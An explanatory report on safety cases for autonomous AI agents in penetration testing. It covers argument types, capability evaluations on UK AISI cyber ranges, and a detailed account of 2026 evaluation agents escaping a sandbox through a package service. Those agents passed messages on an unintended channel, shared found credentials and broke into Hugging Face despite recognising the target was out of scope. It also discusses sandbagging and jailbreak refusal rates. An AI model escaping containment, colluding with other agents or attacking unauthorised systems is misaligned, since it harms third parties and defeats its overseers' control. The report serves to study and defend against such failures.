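# Safety cases for autonomous AI agents in offensive security testing

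## Offensive testing by AI agents, and what a safety case is

Offensive security testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do. People have long done this work with software tools, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, planning and acting over many steps towards a goal. An agent that can break into systems can also break into one it has no permission to test, or damage the one it is testing, so whoever deploys it needs reasons to think it will do neither. A safety case sets out these reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear, offshore oil, rail and defence industries were writing safety cases long before anyone wrote one for an AI model.

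### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not want. It may be a programming error or a careless setting, such as a database password left at the factory default. An exploit is a program or sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix.

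A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, made to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a standard reference published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, divides a test into four phases. During planning, the testers set goals and rules and obtain management's written approval, without yet touching the system. The written agreement, known as the rules of engagement, fixes the scope (the systems and actions the owner has authorised), timing, forbidden actions and contacts. During discovery, the testers find out which machines respond and what software they run, and compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities. During the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A successful exploit often gives a little access that reveals more systems, so the testers return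 to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends in a document that rates the risks and recommends repairs.

A vulnerability scanner reports that a flaw may exist, but a penetration tester proves it by exploiting it in the attack phase. NIST warns that testing may break systems and that even experienced testers can't eliminate this risk. The scope can also be wrong before the attack begins. One mistyped digit in a list of internet addresses can lead a competent tester to attack someone else's system. NIST says testers should check that every public address on such a list belongs to the client.

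An agent goes through much the same stages. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it tools, instructions and limits. To survey a network, the model writes a command for a scanning tool, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. It looks for flaws by comparing the output with what it has learned about similar software. It then picks or writes an exploit, runs it, reads the result and tries something else if the attempt fails. Finally, it writes up its findings, ideally with enough detail for a person to reproduce them.

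Offensive testing used automation before language models. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes older systems such as Cauldron, which combined scanner output, a map of the network and a catalogue of exploits into a set of likely attack paths. These systems followed fixed rules under human supervision. A language model replaces those rules with choices that nobody wrote down in advance.

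*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains why that change matters for safety. A traditional tool's possible actions can be listed, its configuration limits its effects, and only skilled people can operate it. If one of these limits is weak, the tool may still be acceptable because the others hold. For example, a network scanner can disrupt delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can get near that equipment, and the rules of engagement restrict those who do. The paper argues that agents weaken all three limits at once, so a strong limit in one area no longer makes up for a weak one in another.

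Happe and colleagues also trace how quickly the agents improved. In 2023 researchers saw only hints of ability. During 2024 and 2025, better tool use and models trained to reason at length raised some prototypes to the level of junior human testers. After a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, the developers of one research prototype, cochise, reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement. Amazon's cloud division began selling an autonomous penetration testing service in March 2026.

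*The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review of the field, found that most research focuses on discovery and exploitation, while preparation and reporting are underexplored. The safety of the other stages depends on preparation, because that is when people set the scope.

### Three settings with different risks

Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations to find out how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands. The evaluators may set it capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or have it attack a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. Happe and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in one such simulation for the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards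 first, including any cyber classifier (a filter that detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests or outputs), because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Since the targets are fake and no business depends on them, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain the agent's actions, and on control of egress, meaning any route by which traffic can leave. If an egress route is open, a capable model can attack outside systems without its usual safeguards. Several incidents in 2026 began in evaluations of this kind.

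A contracted test of a client's working systems reverses much of this. The owner has agreed to the attack, but the data is real, customers are using the machines, and the network connects to suppliers and neighbours who have not agreed. An agent can do harm while staying within its scope, for instance by crashing a server it had permission to attack. The operator can't seal the agent off, because it has to reach the target to test it, so the test needs other protections. NIST mentions banning particular techniques, restricting tests to certain hours, and stopping where one more step would cause damage. With an agent, the operator can add an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a named person's consent before acting. Happe and colleagues point out that human approval guards against accidents but not malice, because an operator can also approve an attack on a third party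 who never consented.

An agent searching source code for flaws reads the code and may run a private copy of the program to confirm a suspected flaw, but it doesn't attack live systems. The danger lies mostly in the findings, because anyone who has them before the flaws are fixed could attack many people. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited public access to the model. Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish a flaw at once, which forces the maker to act, or to tell the maker privately and publish after the fix. Agents that find flaws in large numbers make this question more urgent.

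A reason for considering an agent safe in one of these settings may not apply in another. A sealed network protects a laboratory evaluation but would make a client's test impossible, and a client's signed permission does not protect the owner of another server that an agent reaches through a flaw in its sandbox.

### Permission

A penetration tester uses the same tools and methods as a criminal, often against the same kind of target, and the owner's permission distinguishes the test from a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime, among other things, to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or beyond one's authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

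Permission covers only what is in scope, so to anyone outside the scope, a test that strays is an attack. But both of the offences just described depend on what somebody intended or knew, and when an agent strays, there may be nobody who intended it. In Happe and colleagues' analysis, responsibility is then spread across the user, the model's provider, the developers of the harness and others. It may be unclear afterwards whom to hold to account, which is one reason to write down the safety argument before the test starts.

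### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. It is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting (quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that one can show to be true or false, such as that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence consists of facts, including test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough to support the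 claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false and which the case must answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a case must specify the conditions under which it holds, and must start from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

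Suppose a club wants to sail a radio-controlled model boat on a park pond that drains into a river. The whole safety case might be five lines long.

- Claim: during Saturday's meeting the boat cannot reach the river.
- Argument: the boat could leave only through the pond's outlet, and a grille with gaps narrower than the hull covers the outlet.
- Evidence: on Saturday morning a member measured the gaps (4 cm) and the hull (15 cm), and walked the whole bank without finding another way out.
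- Defeater: after heavy rain the pond overflows its bank.
- Answer: the club cancels the meeting if the water is above the mark on the post.

A checklist for the same afternoon would have boxes for the grille, the batteries and the first-aid kit, and a careful member could tick them all even if the pond had a second outlet. Buhl and colleagues distinguish following good practice from showing that the outcome is safe enough. A risk register is a table of things that might go wrong, usually with a likelihood, a severity, a countermeasure and a person responsible for each. It includes only the risks that somebody thought of. The entry "boat escapes through outlet: unlikely, grille fitted" gives no reason to believe that the outlet is the only exit or that the grille is fine enough. The safety engineer Tim Kelly described a similar trap, reproduced in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide,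 in which someone writing a safety case asserts that all identified hazards have been dealt with acceptably and simply refers the reader to the hazard log. Checklists and registers are good evidence, but a safety case also needs a written argument that the evidence shows the result is safe enough.

### Where the practice comes from

Accidents led to many safety case requirements. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the nuclear requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to a licensing law in 1959 and its revision in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. After privatisation split the single railway operator into many, *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required the companies to produce safety cases and conform with them. In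 1996, the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

All four reflect a preference for setting goals over prescribing solutions. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the contrast with two British rules from the 1960s. One banned using a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had tested all its safety devices. The other required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely but let them choose how. Under a safety case regime, the operator, who knows the plant best, writes the argument, and a competent and independent regulator challenges it and can forbid the activity. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in a way that departs from it is an offence. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thought preparing the case was more valuable than the document itself.

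How well safety cases work is uncertain. Sujan and colleagues looked at six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted the method because stating one's reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) also call the evidence base poor, but note that such studies are hard to run for any safety method. Some safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with 14 servicemen aboard. The inquiry examined the aircraft's safety case in detail, and its findings, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation summarises for its inspectors, led to a list of common faults. Safety case authors tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Staff at the Nimrod's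 own base had not known that the original case existed.

A traditional safety case relies on a precise specification and on parts that behave predictably, but AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The supplier may also update the model without the system owner's control, so the agent a client approved in March may not be the one running in April. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for tending to write the safety case at release, from tests that found nothing alarming, whereas older industries build the argument from first design to decommissioning.

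### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make about an AI system into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, the last of which relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. For offensive testing, it helps to split control into containment and supervision, because the two fail in different ways. Trustworthiness becomes a narrower argument about how the agent behaves at the edge of the test's scope.

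- An inability argument holds that the agent is not capable of causing the harm, even with nothing to restrain it. The model boat's battery dies halfway across the pond.
- A containment argument holds that whatever the agent does, its effects cannot leave the authorised environment. This is the grille.
- A supervision argument holds that a person or a monitor will notice an out-of-scope action and stop it in time. A club member stands on the bank with the controls.
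- A behaviour argument holds that the model itself will recognise the limit of its scope and stay within it. The boat steers itself and turns back at the buoys.

A developer can combine these arguments, though each has its own typical weakness. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on AI systems that might manipulate people, argues that inability and control arguments both depend on the system's capabilities staying below some threshold. It predicts that both will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, leaving only trustworthiness arguments. Inability and control arguments come under pressure early in penetration testing, because the client is paying for an agent that can break in. A developer can't sensibly offer that client a general inability argument, and any containment has to hold against an agent whose job is finding security gaps.

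## The 2024 safety case template that rested on lack of ability

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for a safety case about an AI model's hacking ability. Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). They built the template on an inability argument, which they thought the simplest and best understood kind. Developers already relied on such arguments, often without writing them down.

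The template is for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and it addresses the harm criminals could do with the model's help. An agent that strays out of scope during a paid test is a different problem. The paper leaves AI systems acting on their own for later research and calls such capabilities speculative.

### How the template works

The template's top-level claim is that releasing the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. The template states this in words, on the grounds that nobody could yet estimate such risks reliably enough to justify a probability. Somebody outside the case decides what counts as unacceptable, after weighing the model's benefits.

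The template connects its top claim to the evidence through two kinds of step. A decomposition breaks a claim into parts that together cover it. A substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a similar, testable one. Each step depends on a further claim, either that the parts are complete or that the replacement is fair, and much of the template's uncertainty lies in these further claims.

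The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble recorded attacks, and novel ones. Only the argument about conventional attacks rests on inability. Nobody can test for an attack that hasn't been thought of, so for novel attacks the developer has to show that it monitors how people use the model, will revise the safety case when something new turns up, and can take the model offline quickly. The template lists two defeaters. Harm may spread faster than the monitors can respond, especially when people have downloaded their own copies of the model. The developer also has a strong commercial reason not to withdraw a product.

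For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This assumes that what is basic for people is basic for models, but models' abilities can be quite uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% on evading detection. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list may have gaps, and the template recommends working with national cybersecurity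 authorities to fill them.

Developers aren't allowed to test a model by attacking a real power grid, so the safety case uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises instead, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The exercises are easy to mark because the agent either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. To set a threshold, the developer measures how well people do without the model. For example, if apprentices with only a search engine solve 12 of 40 exercises and non-experts solve 3, a non-expert working with the model must solve fewer than 12.

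The choice of exercises also has defeaters. Testers under pressure to release might pick exercises that the model does badly on, and skills may combine in a real attack in ways that separate scores miss. The human comparison is a problem too, because volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives. AISI moved away from adapting public capture-the-flag exercises. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and did little to represent defenders watching, so the institute was building its own cyber ranges.

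### When a failed exercise shows inability

At the lowest level of the template, the developer must infer "the model can't do this" from "the model failed these exercises in our tests". This inference needs an extra premise, which is easier to see in notation.

Let *s* be the model's score in testing, *T* the score at which the harm becomes a concern, and *s\** the best score an attacker could get from the same model with any prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget within that attacker's reach. The tests show that *s* < *T*, but the safety case must show that *s\** < *T*. Testers try a few set-ups and attackers may try many, so *s\** can be higher than *s*. If *m* is the most by which it could be higher, then *s\** < *T* follows when *s* + *m* < *T*. A developer who has no idea how large *m* is learns little from the model's failures, however many exercises it failed.

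Goemans and colleagues call it underelicitation when a test understates a model's real ability, and they distinguish two causes. One is that the testers lack effort or skill. To fix this, testers should do what a determined attacker would do: rewrite the prompts, add a web browser and other tools, improve the harness, and train the model further on worked solutions, until more effort brings little improvement. An independent reviewer should then see their records, including transcripts of individual runs. A modest effort may be enough for a case about amateur attackers, but a case about hostile states needs the best methods available.

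Even the best methods leave defeaters. Someone may have a better harness and keep it secret, or add tools after the release that the testers never tried. A state may train the model on its private collection of vulnerabilities. The template therefore sets *T* cautiously low, which amounts to assuming that *m* is large.

Later measurements suggest that a failed test is often weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When AISI ran its cyber ranges on Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve it further. A failure at a fixed budget therefore doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger one. Failures can also be due to chance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview solved Cooling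 Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% fails three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), so a tester who ran only three attempts might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the attack.

The other cause of underelicitation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, for example to avoid a shutdown. The 2024 template describes the models of the day as very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and gives it less weight because the template deals with human misuse. The main protection is the extra training on worked solutions. According to the template, a model could resist this training only after a sudden, large jump in ability, which developers could watch for from one model to the next. The template includes the caveat that the training might still fail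 to bring out a hidden ability, for instance if the worked solutions were poor. Sandbagging matters more for a penetration testing agent, because part of the worry is what the agent itself might do.

### The Zero Energy result

The premise that a leading model can't carry out an attack unaided stopped being true in 2026. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. However, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and none of the defensive tools found on a well-protected network.

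AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences, which include separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines to detect attacks. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research zone and, unlike in earlier ranges, had no planted route to find.

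On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

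The token budget mattered here too. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half would have counted as failures, and the model would have looked unreliable at a task it can do every time.

Several conditions limit what the result shows about real networks. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Software monitored the network for attacks, but no security team was watching or responding. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines, and AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The runs are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside,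 and AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside separately. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

For an inability argument, these conditions matter less than they might seem to. The argument has to hold without safeguards, so it should be tested with them off. Whoever claims inability also bears the burden of proof, so a developer who still wanted to claim that Astra can't take over a hardened network would have to show that it succeeded only because defenders were missing or the start was easier. The published results don't show that. AISI treats those results as a minimum, and a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same easier start, its failures may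 be stronger evidence of a real limit.

The models also did original security research during the runs, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is relevant to the half of the 2024 template's argument that covers novel risks, which relies on the developer's monitoring and quick response rather than on the model's inability.

### Arguments for a model that can break in

OpenAI had given up the inability claim for Astra before releasing it. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" threshold, but it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical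 level for Astra. The developer bears the burden of proof, so OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra lacked the ability.

OpenAI gives other kinds of reasons for releasing Astra. It says it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and runs an alignment evaluation that can block the model from internal use. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring supports an argument based on supervision, and the refusals support one based on behaviour. The refusal rate is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through, and attackers can try repeatedly.

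A penetration test benefits much less from these protections. The tester needs a model that will carry out attacks, so somebody has to relax its refusals for that customer. The behaviour argument then rests on the hope that the agent will respect the scope. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than earlier OpenAI models, but in September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, it more often carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software or suppliers the target depends on.

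Safety cases therefore have to rely more on containment. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is the simplest form of containment. But the setup error was in a router, on a network that specialists had built and whose design the NCSC had helped to review. It did no harm because it only opened one part of the range to another. A similar mistake at the outer edge of a sandbox would open a route out. A containment argument therefore needs evidence about the network as built, not only as designed, ideally from someone who has tried to get out.

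Zero Energy did not test supervision, because nobody was there to step in. However, someone supervising the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have had to stay alert for more than 15 hours or hand over to a colleague partway through.

### Weaker models and narrower tools

An inability argument can still work for a small enough claim. For example, a tool might use a language model to sort a scanner's findings by urgency and draft a report, but have no means of sending anything to the client's network. Its developer can list everything the tool can do, as with the older penetration testing software, and show that the list doesn't include attacking a third party. The argument works even if the model is a strong one, because the inability belongs to the tool as a whole, but it no longer works if somebody gives the tool a command line.

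The argument is harder to make for a general agent built on a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy might support a claim that this agent, with this harness and budget, can't take over a well-defended network. But an agent that strays from its scope may end up somewhere much less well defended. In Irregular's tests, the same model scored 94% on network attack simulations and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a safety case for a penetration test, the inability claim has to cover the weakest system the agent can reach, and few models useful for the work could satisfy that requirement. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

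The claim must also specify its target precisely. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but in AISI's test the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. The two tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

Freely downloadable models are the obvious candidates for an inability argument because they trail the best closed models, but the gap is narrowing. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting that open models will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. An inability argument for an agent that uses one of these models needs a review date, because people find better ways to use a downloaded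 model and replace it with its successor.

### Objections to the method

The oldest objection to safety cases of any kind is that the author usually wants a particular answer. Someone with a model to release or an aircraft to keep flying sets out to show that it is safe and collects evidence that supports this. The Nimrod inquiry found in 2009 that this fault had reduced a safety case to paperwork. The defeater about testers who choose exercises that the model fails is the same worry applied to AI testing.

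It is also hard to know when the case is complete. Goemans and colleagues regard this as perhaps the central problem for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can be sure of having listed all the relevant risks or tried enough test set-ups. Their template leaves some of its completeness claims as assumptions, including the claim that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of underelicitation. It also treats each claim as either true or false. If a case needs eight independent claims and its author is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in future versions, which would at least make this loss of confidence visible.

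The usual reply to the first objection is independent review. The template provides for review of the choice of exercises, the results and the records of how hard the testers tried, among other things. An outside reviewer does not have the developer's motive to reach a convenient answer, but may share the field's mistaken expectations. AISI, which had no model to sell, published the setup error that weakened the headline result of its December evaluation. But it had been wrong about how long the range would remain too hard for models.

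The other reply is to record defeaters, the ways a safety case could fail, so that readers know where to look for trouble. The 2024 template lists better tools and better training data among its defeaters. It leaves several defeaters unanswered, however, and leaves the mitigations to be set out in a full safety case. A list of open defeaters can also become mere paperwork unless somebody has the power to stop the work until they are answered. A regulator can do this in the nuclear and offshore industries, as can a penetration-testing client by refusing to sign the rules of engagement.

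## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: agents leave a closed test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran the test on its own infrastructure, in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

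OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI never meant them to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

### The argument behind the test

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which the agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never planned to release. It ran both without cyber classifiers, as is usual in capability tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model.

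Each agent worked inside a container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine, with a command line and ordinary programming tools. The agents needed to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of other people's code. OpenAI didn't want the containers to fetch packages from the internet themselves, so it ran its own package service using a product called Artifactory. The containers could reach this service, which could reach the internet to collect packages. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled centrally.

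OpenAI published no safety case for this arrangement, but the arrangement implies one. Its top claim is that running ExploitGym with the safeguards off can't harm anyone outside the test. Five smaller claims support it:

- The containers can't reach the internet.
- The package service gives the agents packages and nothing else.
- Each agent works alone, so whatever it discovers stays in its own run.
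- The agents attack only the targets that OpenAI has assigned to them.
- If something goes wrong, monitoring will show it and somebody will stop the run in time.

The first three make up a containment argument. The fourth is a behaviour argument and the last a supervision argument.

### How the claims held up

The containers had no direct internet connection, as claimed, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to get out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary of the technical report, says the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But the containers could still reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so containment depended on that service.

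OpenAI assumed that a service built to hand out packages would do nothing else, even for a user trying hard to misuse it. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the service and escaped through it. It's hard to see what evidence could have supported the assumption. ExploitGym measures how well a model discovers and exploits flaws, so the containment claim depended on a result that the test was supposed to provide. For a hacking test, the cautious assumption is that the agent can break any single piece of software it can reach.

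OpenAI also assumed that agents with no tool for talking to each other would work alone. But as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents all shared the package service, which isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents noticed traces of other agents, began leaving notes, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public web, and posted them for the others. The next day the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds of agents were exploiting it. Limiting what one agent can do within its budget is of little use if another agent can continue its work.

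The same product therefore undermined two barriers, the one between the agents and the internet and the one between the agents themselves. Although these look separate on a diagram of the sandbox, they can't be counted as independent protections, because they could fail together. The package service also linked unrelated tests. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access.

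The agents' instructions covered the fourth claim. According to Wijk and colleagues, they told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail the task, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not released the exact prompt. Many agents recognised the limit. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This recognition very rarely changed what they did, so a behaviour argument must show that agents obey a limit as well as recognise it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access.

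OpenAI had systems that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Its ordinary infrastructure security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The first alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Chances to stop the run

The first signs came in May, during training. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on online files it couldn't reach tried to attack the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. The team's observations disproved two of the containment claims more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI says the leaders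 who handled the security incident in July didn't know about the board or its significance.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It seems the most serious of them, because the alert worked and the responders understood much of what was happening. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision.

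The run continued for another week before the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that somebody had taken over the service at administrator level. The outage might not have happened if the agents had sent less traffic. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and brought up a rebuilt copy. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

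The repair left two problems. The package service still sat between the sandbox and the internet, so the containment argument still depended on it having no other flaw that the agents could find. The internal model was also the same one OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. The rebuild wiped the messages but did not remove anything the model had learned from the episode.

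Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Before the restart, someone needed to explain why the package service could now be trusted to contain the agents, and OpenAI's evidence was that it had closed the flaw it knew about.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI did not know this was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

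Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. This activity came from separate attacks on OpenAI itself, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Less than three hours after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI announced the link publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* states that its security team discovered the activity internally. The 19 July alert came eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face announced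 it.

The 27 June alert, the 4 July outage, the start of the intrusion and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends. The timing may not have mattered, but a safety case that relies on a person to stop a run needs that person to be available at weekends and to know they have the authority to stop it. Throughout June and July, the run continued unless somebody found grounds to stop it. OpenAI's later plan includes settling who decides to pause an activity and who approves resuming it, which suggests that nobody clearly owned these decisions.

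### What the outside researchers could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning.

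On their first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. After they said so in their draft, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. They tested its completeness by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. Based on this test, they believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

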